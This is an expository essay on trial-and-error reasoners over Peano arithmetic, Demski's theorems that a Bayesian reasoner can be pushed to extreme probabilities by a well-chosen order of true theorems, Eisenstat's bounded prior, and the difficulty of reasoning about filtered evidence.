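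The theorem shows only that no trial-and-error procedure can settle on all the consequences of the undecided universal sentences together. A program can still learn which universal sentences are undecided, by guessing "undecided" until it finds a proof or a refutation in PA. And if we add a single undecided sentence such as Con(PA) to PA, a program can list everything that follows. So the theorem does not show that any particular undecided sentence is impossible for us to settle.

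### What the reasoner knows about itself

*Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså 2017) discusses what experimental logics imply for mechanism, the view that the mind works like a machine, and for whether a reasoner can know that it is consistent. A familiar argument against mechanism is that people can know that they are consistent, whereas no consistent formal theory can prove its own consistency, so people are not formal theories. However, the second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. No algorithm can recognise axioms for a completion of PA, so the theorem does not apply to what a trial-and-error reasoner believes in the long run. Kaså's abstract on PhilArchive calls experimental logics "rather crude" representations of theories that evolve over time, but they can still reveal this gap in the argument against mechanism.

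Magari's reasoner can prove something that resembles its own consistency. PA proves that 0 = 1 is never a final thesis:

1. If PA is consistent, then whenever the reasoner derives 0 = 1 from its current beliefs, it withdraws proposals until the derivation no longer works. It therefore never settles on 0 = 1.
2. If PA is inconsistent, the reasoner never settles on anything, so it does not settle on 0 = 1 either.

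This argument works whether or not PA is consistent, so it gives the reasoner no reason to trust PA. The same is true of the proof that Feferman's backtracking system is consistent. If ¬Con(PA) comes first on the list, the reasoner permanently believes that PA is inconsistent. By step 2, it also believes that it will never settle on anything. That belief is false, but from it the reasoner correctly concludes that it will never settle on 0 = 1.

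At any stage, the reasoner knows very little about which of its beliefs will last. If PA is consistent, whatever it has derived from PA alone will last, and so will its rejection of anything that PA alone refutes. But any other proposal it holds may turn out to contradict earlier ones, and a proposal it has dropped may return once it drops an earlier one. The reasoner cannot use the limit on the number of withdrawals to tell when the next one will come. For example, it can withdraw f₀ at most once, but no program can compute in general how long it must search before that withdrawal is ruled out.

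The reasoner may also take a very long time to withdraw an axiom. If it starts from ZFC and first sees the earlier pair "CH or ¬S" and "not CH, or ¬S", it will drop the second only after a derivation of about 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

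## A Bayesian reasoner shown only true theorems

All the reasoners so far either accept a statement or don't. A mathematician can also think Goldbach's conjecture is very probably true without claiming to know it. A reasoner that works like this gives each statement a probability, and it need not accept a statement just because it is consistent. To change its mind, a presenter must show it something it counts as evidence. Suppose it counts only theorems of PA as evidence. Since PA is sound, everything it learns from the presenter is true.

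The reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has seen any proofs. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A ∧ B) divided by P(B). When the reasoner learns a theorem T, it updates by Bayes' rule, so its new probability for each sentence A is its old P(A | T). The calculations below are easier with odds, which are P(A) divided by P(¬A). Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 1/2, and odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1/5.

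Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) proves that a presenter can push such a reasoner's probability for an unsettled sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Demski calls the reasoner trollable. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's.

### Three conditions on the prior

The theorem applies to any prior P that meets these conditions:

1. P is computable. Given any sentence, a program can calculate its probability to any desired accuracy.
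2. P is propositionally coherent. It obeys the laws of probability as far as propositional logic can check them, so tautologies have probability 1, P(A) = P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B), and sentences that a truth table shows to be equivalent have the same probability.
3. No theorem of PA has probability 0.

The second condition doesn't require P to give PA's theorems probability 1, although they are all true, because a program that computed such a P could separate the sentences PA proves from the sentences PA refutes. No program can do this, by the same argument that showed no program can sort sentences into provable and unprovable. A separating program would always halt, answering "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second, and could give either answer to independent sentences. The requirement that it always halt matters, as a commenter on Demski's *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* points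 out. A program can easily search for a proof and a refutation side by side, but on an independent sentence it will search forever.

A prior that gave every theorem probability 1 would give every refutable sentence probability 0. If that prior were computable, a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by approximating each probability and checking whether it was nearer to 1 or 0. No program can do this, so a computable prior must give some theorems probability less than 1.

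Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, trace this conflict to two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any theory of inductive reasoning: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner. An older framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities, so no program can calculate them either. Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability, which gives probabilities that a formula can define but a program still cannot calculate.

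The third condition, which Demski calls weak non-dogmatism, ensures that the reasoner can learn any theorem. The reasoner cannot apply Bayes' rule to a theorem of probability 0, because that requires dividing by 0. More generally, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) notes that no evidence can raise a probability of 0. A reasoner who meets all three conditions still meets them after learning a theorem T. If T′ is another theorem, then so is T ∧ T′, which therefore had nonzero probability, so T′ still has nonzero probability after the reasoner learns T. The presenter can therefore keep using the same method.

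### Lowering a probability with a true theorem

Suppose that the reasoner gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1/2. The presenter has calculated some remote decimal digit of π and found that it is 4. The reasoner hasn't calculated this digit and sees no connection between it and the conjecture, so it gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10. The presenter now shows it this theorem:

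If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then the digit is 4.

PA proves this because it proves that the digit is 4. But the reasoner had thought that, if the conjecture was true, the digit had only a 1/10 chance of being 4. It must now rule out every case in which the conjecture is true and the digit is not 4, but no case in which the conjecture is false. The odds on Goldbach's conjecture therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:10, and its probability from 1/2 to 1/11. Repeating this with two more digits would lower the probability to 1/1,001.

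A better reasoner might calculate the digits of π for itself, but the presenter can always find another theorem to use. Let A be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The proof has two steps.

**There is a theorem B for which P(B | A) is at most 1/2.** Suppose P(B | A) were greater than 1/2 for every theorem B. If PA refutes a sentence C, then ¬C is a theorem, so P(¬C | A) is greater than 1/2 and P(C | A) is less than 1/2. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating P(X | A) for any sentence X and comparing it with 1/2, but no program can separate them.

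**Learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds of A by P(B | A).** PA proves A → B because it proves B. By propositional logic, A ∧ (A → B) is equivalent to A ∧ B, and ¬A ∧ (A → B) is equivalent to ¬A. The new odds are therefore

P(A ∧ B) / P(¬A) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(¬A).

So the theorem A → B at least halves the odds of A.

(The first step needs a little more care if the program can only approximate probabilities, since it may never find out whether a number is exactly 1/2. The argument then shows that some theorem has a probability below 0.6 given A. Given A and that theorem, some second theorem also has a probability below 0.6. The conjunction of the two is a theorem whose probability given A is below 0.36.)

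To raise the probability of A, the presenter does the same thing to ¬A. It finds a theorem B for which P(B | ¬A) is at most 1/2 and shows the reasoner that ¬A implies B. This at least halves the odds of ¬A and so at least doubles the odds of A. In the example, the presenter would show that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then the digit is 4.

Suppose that A starts at even odds and that each theorem exactly halves or doubles them:

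| What the presenter shows | Odds of A afterwards | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten theorems of the form "A implies B" | 1 to 1,024 | 1/1,025 |
| Ten theorems of the form "not A implies B" | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten more of the same form | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Twenty of the form "A implies B" | 1 to 1,024 | 1/1,025 |

If some of the first ten theorems more than halve the odds, the ten together bring A's probability below 1/1,025. The presenter needs a new B each time, because once the reasoner has learned A → B, its probability for B given A is 1. The reasoner's updated probabilities meet the same conditions, so a suitable B always exists, and the presenter can find one by going through PA's theorems and calculating the reasoner's probability for each.

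The presenter can continue as long as the probability of A stays strictly between 0 and 1. If we strengthen the third condition so that only propositional contradictions have probability 0, we can guarantee this for every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. No theorems of PA can then move such a sentence's probability to exactly 0 or 1, so the presenter can make that probability swing between 1/1,025 and 1,024/1,025 forever.

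The presenter can also mislead the reasoner about a sentence A that PA refutes. Since ¬A is a theorem, so is ¬A ∧ B for any theorem B. By the third condition, ¬A ∧ B has positive probability, so the presenter can keep doubling the odds of A without reducing the probability of ¬A to zero. The reasoner can become almost certain of A and remain so until someone shows it the refutation.

### The half of the evidence that the presenter leaves out

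The presenter has told no lies, and the reasoner has applied Bayes' rule correctly. But the presenter knew that the digit was 4 and revealed only that it was 4 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it had gone on to show that the digit is 4 if the conjecture is false, the reasoner would have known the digit. Together the two theorems multiply the odds of A by

P(B | A) / P(B | ¬A),

which is exactly what learning B would have done. In the example this ratio is 1, and the conjecture returns to 1/2.

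A person who read the whole proof would notice that it calculates the digit without using Goldbach's conjecture, and so would also learn B. The reasoner in the theorem updates only on the proof's last line, which is a limitation of the model. But even for a reasoner who learns B, B may favour one side, and the presenter can choose which theorems to prove first.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* discusses a simpler case of selective reporting. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and at first the two are equally likely. A reporter who never makes false statements flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, making them 8 to 1. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the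 odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The right conclusion depends on how the reporter chose what to report, and our reasoner ignores this.

### Learning that a theorem is provable

Demski himself was interested in a reasoner that, on learning a theorem B, updates on Prov(B), the statement that PA proves B, instead of on B itself. He had proposed this in an earlier post, *naturalistic logical updates*, which left open whether the reasoner's probabilities would settle as it learned more theorems.

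His reasons came from a decision puzzle he took from Vladimir Slepnev. An honest and almost perfect predictor has calculated the millionth binary digit of π. Before learning the result, it committed to asking you for $100 if the digit is 0, and to giving you $10,000 if the digit is 1, but only if you would have paid had the digit been 0. It then tells you that the digit is 0. Someone who did not know the digit would approve of a policy of paying, because it gains $4,950 on average, but someone who had already worked out that the digit is 0 would see only a loss of $100. A reasoner who keeps proving theorems may therefore come to reject policies that it approved of earlier.

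Demski wanted a prior that the reasoner could still use to judge its policies after proving more theorems. In ordinary cases, where no predictor is involved, the reasoner should then do whatever was best under the prior for the case where it found a given proof. Under the prior, proving B is an event in which some theorem-prover prints B. The reasoner should treat this event the same way whether it happens in its own theorem-prover or in another computer that uses the same logic. So Demski had the reasoner update on the provability of B.

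For this to work, the reasoner has to believe that if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for sentences B that it already proves. Demski therefore made the prior coherent with a logic called GLS, which contains every true general principle about provability in PA, including Prov(B) → B. The more familiar provability logic, GL, contains only the principles that PA can prove. It allows B to be provable but false, so a reasoner who used GL would learn little about B from Prov(B).

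A program can decide what follows in GLS, which lets Demski construct a computable prior. The procedure draws sentences at random, from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, and accepts each one that is consistent in GLS with those already accepted. P(A) is the probability that A is eventually accepted. This is Lindenbaum's construction with a random order and a consistency test that a program can run. To approximate P(A), a program works through the possible sequences of draws until either A or ¬A has been accepted in nearly all of them.

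The drawback is that GLS treats a sentence beginning with "every number" as a single unit. As Demski notes, it does not count "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" as equivalent. But such a reasoner cannot come to believe ¬Con(PA). If PA proved a contradiction, then by the principle above the contradiction would be true, which is impossible, so the reasoner gives Con(PA) probability 1.

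A presenter can still mislead the reasoner about other sentences. Write ◇A for ¬Prov(¬A), the statement that PA does not refute A, and suppose that P(◇A) is strictly between 0 and 1. The presenter again shows the reasoner theorems of the form A → B, where B is a theorem.

1. If PA refutes A, it proves A → B for every B. Learning that A → B is provable therefore rules out none of the cases in which ◇A is false. So it multiplies the odds of ◇A by P(Prov(A → B) | ◇A).
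2. For some theorem B, this factor is at most 1/2. Suppose that it is greater than 1/2 for every theorem. If PA refutes C, then ¬C is a theorem, so Prov(A → ¬C) has a probability above 1/2 given ◇A. PA cannot prove both A → C and A → ¬C unless it refutes A. So Prov(A → C) has a probability below 1/2 given ◇A, and a program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences.
3. The reasoner believes Prov(¬A) → ¬A, which is equivalent to A → ◇A. Hence P(A) is never greater than P(◇A), and it falls towards 0 with it.

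Demski's published proof uses a different second step, the claim that some theorem B has P(◇B | ◇A) at most 1/2. One inequality in his argument for this claim is reversed, and the claim can fail if the reasoner thinks that PA decides very little. The argument above reaches his conclusion without that claim.

To raise the probability of A, the presenter applies the method to ¬A. The presenter can raise or lower it whenever the reasoner gives some probability to PA proving A and some to PA refuting A. This version is therefore slightly more robust than the first, in which any probability strictly between 0 and 1 was enough. The method doesn't work on a sentence that the reasoner is certain PA leaves undecided.

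But for some sentences the reasoner never reaches such certainty. Suppose that for every sentence X, either Prov(X) or Prov(¬X) eventually had probability 0. With Demski's prior, a program can detect when this happens, so it could simulate the updates until one of them did. If PA proves X, then Prov(X) is a true existential sentence and hence itself a theorem, so its probability never reaches 0. The program would therefore find that Prov(¬X) reaches 0 if PA proves X, and that Prov(X) does if PA refutes X. It would again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

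The presenter can use these sentences to keep the reasoner from ever settling. It starts with any list of PA's theorems. After the nth theorem, it takes the first n sentences still open to manipulation and inserts extra theorems that push the reasoner's probability for each one below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. If the list contains every theorem, the reasoner eventually sees them all but never stops changing its mind, solely because of the order in which it sees them.

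### Why predicting the presenter does not help

Someone suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its evidence came from. If you see only red balls from a pit of coloured balls, you should conclude less about the pit when you suspect someone is picking out the red ones. A reasoner who expected the presenter to keep producing theorems against A would not be surprised by them and would hardly change its mind. Demski also hoped for a prior that only a presenter with more computing power could mislead.

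On 20 May 2016 he published a result that rules out both hopes for priors of this kind. It uses a presenter who is very easy to predict. This presenter lists all of PA's theorems as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and shows the reasoner

A → B₁, A → B₂, A → B₃, …

without looking at the reasoner's beliefs at all. We can follow the argument with the first kind of reasoner, who updates on the theorems themselves. After n steps it has learned that A implies B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ, so the odds of A have been multiplied by

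P(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ | A).

This number can only fall as n grows. Suppose that it does not fall to 0, but approaches some positive limit c.

1. For some N, the number is already below 1.1c.
2. Let Q be the reasoner's probabilities given A and the first N theorems. If B is any theorem, the probability that B and the first N theorems are all true, given A, is at least c. So Q(B) is at least c/1.1c, which is more than 0.9.
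3. If PA refutes C, then ¬C is a theorem, so Q(C) is less than 0.1.
4. Q is computable, because N is a fixed number that a programmer could write into the program. So a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

That is impossible, so the number falls to 0 and the odds of A fall with it. The same argument works for the reasoner who updates on provability, with Prov(A → B) in place of B and ◇A in place of A.

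The same presenter therefore defeats every prior that meets the conditions, including priors backed by far more computing power. No single theorem has to halve the odds. For a reasoner who knows a lot of mathematics, the odds may fall only slightly at each step, but these small drops add up.

The reasoner cannot protect itself by predicting the theorems, which is strange because a simple program prints the whole sequence. If the theorems were meaningless strings, a good predictor would soon expect each one with near certainty. But the reasoner has to keep its probabilities coherent, and if A is true, then A → Bₙ is equivalent to Bₙ, so expecting one means expecting the other. To be nearly certain of the entire sequence in advance, the reasoner would have to be nearly certain of all PA's theorems at once, and no computable prior allows this. Demski concluded that a reasoner who wanted this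 protection would need an uncomputable or incoherent prior, or else would have to predict obvious patterns less confidently than it should.

Without A, the same argument shows that P(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ) falls to 0, so the reasoner considers it infinitely unlikely that all of PA's theorems are true. Demski mentions hearing of a related result called "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". If we penalise a reasoner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, a computable reasoner's total penalty for mathematics grows without limit.

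This explains why familiar results about Bayesian learning do not help here. They typically show that a reasoner's probabilities will settle except on data to which its prior gives probability 0. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses the theory of algorithmic randomness to study the data that a computable reasoner should regard as typical. The full list of PA's theorems is not typical for any reasoner of our kind, because its prior gives that list probability 0.

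### Choosing one's own proofs

The one reliable defence against an outside presenter is for the reasoner to prove theorems faster than the presenter can show them, so that it has nothing left to learn from the presenter. The reasoner must also stick to its own order of work, because a presenter who could influence that order would regain control.

Demski worried less about hostile presenters than about a reasoner misleading itself through the order in which it proves theorems. He used the presenter mainly to illustrate a bad order of proof, and asked whether a reasoner could avoid misleading itself by following certain principles in choosing what to prove next. His theorems do not show that every order is bad, but he knew of none that was guaranteed to be good.

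The formula for the odds shows how a reasoner might mislead itself unintentionally. Learning that A implies B never raises the probability of A, because P(B | A) is never more than 1. A reasoner that investigates A only by deriving its consequences, without checking which are true, can therefore only lose confidence in A. If it looks only for statements that imply A, its confidence can only go up. As an example of losing confidence, Demski notes that people may become less confident of the axiom of choice when they learn that it lets us turn one ball into two. That seems a reasonable response to one strange consequence, but responding the same way to an endless supply of unchecked consequences would lead the reasoner to reject any axiom.

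A reader of Demski's post proposed a remedy. Whenever the theorem-prover finds that A implies B, it should immediately prove that ¬A implies B as well. The reader thought that the probability of A might then still fluctuate, but only within a certain range. We have seen that the pair of theorems is equivalent to B, so this rule makes the reasoner finish checking each consequence before it derives the next. After n pairs the odds of A have been multiplied by

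P(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ | A) / P(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ | ¬A).

The numerator and denominator both fall to 0 if the prover goes through all the theorems, and the three conditions don't keep their ratio within bounds. The remedy removes the simplest way of misleading oneself, but it doesn't guarantee that the probability of A will settle or stay away from 0 and 1.

The order in which a reasoner sees theorems can matter even if its beliefs about sentences that nobody will ever settle do not. A proof or refutation eventually fixes the probability of every other sentence, but the reasoner may have to act before then, while a bad order can still make it almost certain of the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant later wrote in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that updating a Bayesian prior on whatever we prove does not seem to capture mathematical intuition very well, unless we restrict the subject and choose the prior carefully.

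### Demski's doubts about his assumptions

Demski at first saw a dilemma. He thought that a reasoner who responds to proofs in some way other than Bayes' rule will want to change itself to use the rule, because it expects the rule to lead to better decisions. But a reasoner who uses the rule is easier to mislead. He found the trolling theorem "concerning but not yet totally damning" for his approach, and wrote that the approach depended on how good this argument for Bayes' rule was. On 18 June 2016 he published his reasons for thinking the argument was not good enough.

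His first doubt was about updating on provability. The reasoner was supposed to plan for a future in which it had a proof of B. But having a proof in hand is a different event from B's being provable, and the prior can imagine a future self who seems to have a proof of B although B is not provable. The plan therefore needs a special connection between the reasoner's own theorem-prover and its beliefs, and it won't automatically extend the same trust to other computers, as Demski had wanted. Once the reasoner has that connection, it may not need GLS at all. (Miëtek Bak had suggested to him a logic with names for individual proofs, in which "p is a proof of B" replaces "B is provable". Demski thought it promising but did not work it out.)

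The second doubt undermines the case for Bayes' rule itself. Demski had run together two ways in which a reasoner can approve of its future beliefs:

- It can require that, after any given proof, its future probabilities equal its present probabilities conditional on that proof. This is Bayes' rule.
- It can be willing to defer to its future self. If it learned that its future probability for a sentence would be 0.8, it would now give that sentence a probability of 0.8.

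The second attitude is enough for the reasoner to approve of the plans its future self will make. It implies the first if the reasoner knows exactly how it will respond to each proof. But a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics is usually also uncertain about the results of its own future calculations. It can trust a complicated method of revising its beliefs without being able to predict the results, much as I can trust a calculator without knowing what it will display.

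So a reasoner can respond to theorems without using Bayes' rule and still have no reason to change itself. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, does this with probabilities that behave like market prices. A reasoner can also keep Bayes' rule if it updates on more than the theorem. In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that also accounts for each theorem's place in the sequence. No order of theorems can push that prior's probabilities to the extremes.

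## A prior that no ordering of proofs can push to the extremes

Demski published Sam Eisenstat's prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. The prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and the reasoner who holds it still updates by Bayes' rule. The trolling theorems don't apply to this reasoner because it updates on the fact that the presenter announced theorem T at step n, whereas the reasoners in the last section updated on T's truth or provability. Updating on announcements requires probabilities for every possible sequence of them, and Eisenstat took these from an older construction of Demski's.

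### Random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) uses the same kind of random process as the GLS prior in the last section, but tests for consistency in full first-order logic. The process draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. Every sentence φ has a positive weight μ(φ), its chance of coming up on any draw, and the weights add up to 1. Shorter sentences usually have larger weights. The probability of φ is again the chance that the process ever keeps φ.

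These probabilities are coherent in full first-order logic. The process eventually draws every sentence and never rejects a provable one, so provable sentences have probability 1. It also keeps exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so their probabilities add up to 1.

No computable prior gives every theorem probability 1, so Demski's prior is not computable, but he showed how to approximate it. A program builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for t steps and drops the new sentence if it finds one. It stops when the theory contains φ or ¬φ, then increases t and starts a new theory. Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so the share of theories that contain φ approaches the prior's probability for φ, although the program cannot compute how close the share is.

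Demski quotes Haim Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Later mathematicians refuted this. While t is too small for the program to find the refutation, the program treats Mersenne's claim just like a sentence that has no refutation.

### Updating on the announcement

Eisenstat made two changes. The first was to test only for propositional consistency, as Bernardi and Montagna's system does. A truth table can check this, so the prior is computable. Suppose μ(φ) = 0.01 and μ(¬φ) = 0.02. Each draw has a 3% chance of being φ or ¬φ. Once either is drawn, the kept sentences imply φ or ¬φ, because the process rejects a sentence only if those it has already kept imply its negation. The chance that 227 draws include neither is less than one in a thousand, so a program can calculate the probability of φ to within about 0.001 by examining the first 227 draws.

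The second change was to treat the sentences the process keeps, in order, as the presenter's announcements. When the presenter announces T at step n, the reasoner rules out every sequence whose nth sentence is not T. In effect, it restarts the random process from the actual announcements, and its new probability for φ is the chance that φ appears in the continuation.

The earlier example shows why this helps. A is Goldbach's conjecture, B gives the value of a remote digit of π, and the presenter announces A → B. If ¬A occurs anywhere in a sequence, A → B must also occur, perhaps much later, because it follows from ¬A. If A occurs, A → B occurs only if B does. Learning that A → B is true therefore favours ¬A. But in many of the sequences that contain ¬A, the process draws A → B only after ¬A has made it inevitable, and learning that A → B came first rules those sequences out. An announcement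 of A → B at step 1 is surprising whether or not A is true, so it lowers the probability of A by less than learning only that A → B is true would.

Now let the presenter announce A → B₁, A → B₂ and so on up to A → Bₙ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the Bs are unrelated to each other and that no other sentences bear on A. A comes out true if the process draws it before ¬A and before any of the sentences ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ. So the probability of A is at least

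μ(A) / (μ(A) + μ(¬A) + μ(¬B₁) + … + μ(¬Bₙ)).

Each announcement adds a term to the denominator, but the weights of all sentences add up to 1, so the denominator never exceeds 1. Suppose A has weight 0.01, ¬A has weight 0.02, and each B and each ¬B has weight 0.001. Before any announcement, the probability of A is 1/3. After ten implications it is at least 1/4, and after a hundred at least 1/13. A reasoner who updated only on the truth of the implications would halve the odds of A each time, so its probability would fall to about 1/2,049 after ten.

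### How far a probability can move

The general bound needs no such simplifications. Suppose that the announcements so far imply neither φ nor ¬φ by propositional logic. Then the process could keep φ next. It does so with probability μ(φ)/Z, where Z is the total weight of the sentences that are consistent with the announcements. Z is at most 1, so φ has a probability of at least μ(φ). The same argument gives ¬φ at least μ(¬φ), and therefore

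μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ).

This holds after any announcements in any order, until they settle φ.

With weights of 0.01 and 0.02, the probability of φ must stay between 0.01 and 0.98. That still leaves a lot of room. The odds can lie anywhere from 1 to 99 up to 49 to 1, which is enough for twelve successive doublings. If PA refutes φ and the presenter withholds the refutation, the bounds do not stop the reasoner from becoming 98% confident of a falsehood. (They also don't show that the presenter can get it that far.)

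Most sentences have much weaker protection, because at most 100 can have a weight of 0.01 or more. In notes from a workshop on priors of this kind, Hahn proposes that a sentence which might be true should have a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. For a 100-bit sentence, that minimum is less than 10⁻³⁰.

With a floor this low, a presenter can still push the probability of φ very close to zero. Suppose that φ and ¬φ each weigh 10⁻³⁰, and that the presenter knows fifty unrelated theorems B₁, …, B₅₀ that the reasoner hasn't seen. Let each of these theorems and each of their negations weigh 10⁻⁶. After the presenter announces φ → B₁, the process will almost certainly draw B₁ or ¬B₁ long before it draws φ or ¬φ. Half the time it draws ¬B₁ first, which excludes φ. The announcement therefore nearly halves the odds of φ, just as in the last section. All fifty implications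 together reduce its probability from 1/2 to about one in a quadrillion, which is still far above the floor.

The weights also have to shrink along any infinite family of sentences, such as "program 1 never halts", "program 2 never halts" and so on. The bounds can therefore guarantee a fixed margin between a probability and the extremes for only finitely many members of the family. We could give large weights to a list of sentences we consider important. But mathematicians often prove a whole family by one argument, such as induction, and it is hard to see why the reasoner should be safe from manipulation about the first thousand members and not about the rest.

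### Why the probabilities settle

Under Eisenstat's prior, the probability of every sentence also converges, whatever the presenter announces, provided the announcements are propositionally consistent. This property may matter more than the bounds. Demski's post proves it, and a commenter gave a simpler proof, which goes roughly as follows. Take any sentence φ and any small margin ε.

1. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that contains φ and is so large that all the sentences outside it together weigh less than ε × μ(φ). This is possible because the weights add up to 1.
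2. Restart the process from the announcements so far. The chance that it draws φ before it draws anything outside Φ is more than 1/(1 + ε), and so more than 1 − ε.
3. When that happens, every draw up to that point belongs to Φ. Whether the process keeps φ then depends only on those draws and on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ the announcements still allow.
4. If Φ has k sentences, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations. An announcement can rule out a combination but can never bring one back, so after some step N the presenter rules out no more.
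5. From step N on, the probability of φ changes by less than ε.

The proof also limits how often the presenter can manipulate the reasoner. Every change of ε or more in the probability of φ uses up at least one combination, so there can be at most 2ᵏ − 1 such changes. For a weight of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, Φ has to contain all but a thousandth of the total weight, so k may be in the thousands. That would make the limit enormous, but the reasoners in the last section had no limit.

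Unlike the familiar theorems about Bayesian convergence, this proof allows no exceptions, so it covers the full list of PA's theorems.

It also shows that the order of the announcements doesn't affect the limit of the reasoner's probabilities. Suppose two presenters announce the same sentences in different orders. Ruling out a combination takes only finitely many announcements, so both presenters eventually rule out the same ones. The two probabilities for φ then differ by less than ε, and since ε can be as small as we like, they have the same limit. A presenter can still influence the limit by leaving sentences out. If it announces A → B₁, A → B₂ and so on forever, without announcing the Bs themselves, the reasoner may end up giving A an unfairly low probability. But if it eventually announces every theorem of PA, its earlier selection doesn't affect the limit.

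In that case the limit gives probability 1 to PA's theorems and 0 to the sentences that PA refutes, and it is coherent in full first-order logic although each step checked only propositional logic. Once the presenter has announced all the theorems, a combination of truth values survives only if it is consistent with PA, so the limit is the result of starting Demski's random process from PA and testing for consistency in full first-order logic. The reasoner's final probability for an independent sentence is the chance that a reasoner following the ideal consistency rule would accept it from a random presenter. In the earlier sections one order of presentation led to Con(PA) and another to ¬Con(PA), whereas Eisenstat's reasoner ends up with an average over the orders.

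This average does not favour true sentences. Because ¬Con(PA) is independent of PA, its probability never falls below its weight in the average, so no number of theorems makes the reasoner certain that PA is consistent. Likewise, the probability of any universal sentence that PA leaves undecided can't rise above 1 minus the weight of its negation, even if the reasoner sees the sentence confirmed for one number after another without end. Demski noted in 2012 that under his older prior, a generalisation's probability does not approach 1 as its instances are confirmed, and he considered this undesirable in some cases.

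No program can calculate the step N by which the probabilities have nearly settled, even if a program prints all of PA's theorems for the reasoner. If one could, it could also calculate the limit and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Like the probabilities that Mercier and colleagues describe, the limit can be defined in arithmetic but not computed. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) objects to results of this type because coherence in the limit does not constrain any particular finite approximation. Knowing that its probabilities will eventually be coherent is little help to a reasoner who has to act next week, and next week's probabilities still depend on the order in which it heard the theorems.

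### A presenter who draws sentences at random

Eisenstat's reasoner treats the presenter as a device that draws sentences at random according to μ. Few presenters work this way. After one has announced a million sentences of the form A → B, anyone watching would expect another, but the reasoner doesn't, because past sentences affect the next draw only through the consistency test. Demski concluded in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that a computable and coherent prior would have to be less confident of obvious patterns than it should be, and Eisenstat's prior is about as underconfident of them as a prior can be.

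The reasoner is also wrong about what it will hear. The reasoner is certain that the presenter will eventually announce either Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA), but a presenter who sticks to PA's theorems will announce neither. And since the prior is computable, the reasoner assigns probability 0 to all of PA's theorems being true, as we saw in the last section. It therefore expects the presenter to contradict PA sooner or later, and hearing a million theorems does not weaken this expectation.

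Demski's 2012 prior also learns badly from statistics. Hahn asks that a reasoner who learns that 90% of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true should give each a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires otherwise, and he reports that the prior fails this test. A prior based on random draws could fail in the following way. Suppose the reasoner knows that exactly 90 of 100 sentences are true. Sentences about small numbers are shorter and weigh more, so the process probably settles φ(0) before most of the others. If φ(0) and its negation have equal weights, φ(0) gets a probability near 1/2, and the probabilities of the later sentences must be higher on average to compensate.

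### Could the reasoner use a better model of the presenter?

The natural remedy is to replace the random device with a list of hypotheses about how the presenter chooses what to announce. The reasoner could then learn from experience which hypothesis is right, and discount the evidence accordingly. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that this runs into trouble even when the presenter is simple enough to predict. He considers a Bayesian listener who meets four conditions:

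- For any set of sentences that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- The listener trusts the speaker. Given that the speaker claims X, the listener gives X probability 1.
- The probabilities of X and ¬X never add up to more than 1.
- A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

Demski argues that no listener can meet all four conditions. By the first condition, the listener gives positive probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA. Some finite series of remarks would raise that probability above 1/2. For each theorem, the listener would then think it more likely than not that the speaker will claim it at some point. Because the listener trusts the speaker, it has to give every theorem a probability above 1/2. By the third condition, it gives every refutable sentence a probability below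 1/2. A program could then use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

The listener may find it easy to predict the speaker's next remark, since a theorem-prover that works through PA's proofs in order is a short program and the listener can run a copy of it. But the listener's beliefs about arithmetic have to reflect everything the speaker will ever say, and no program can work that out in advance.

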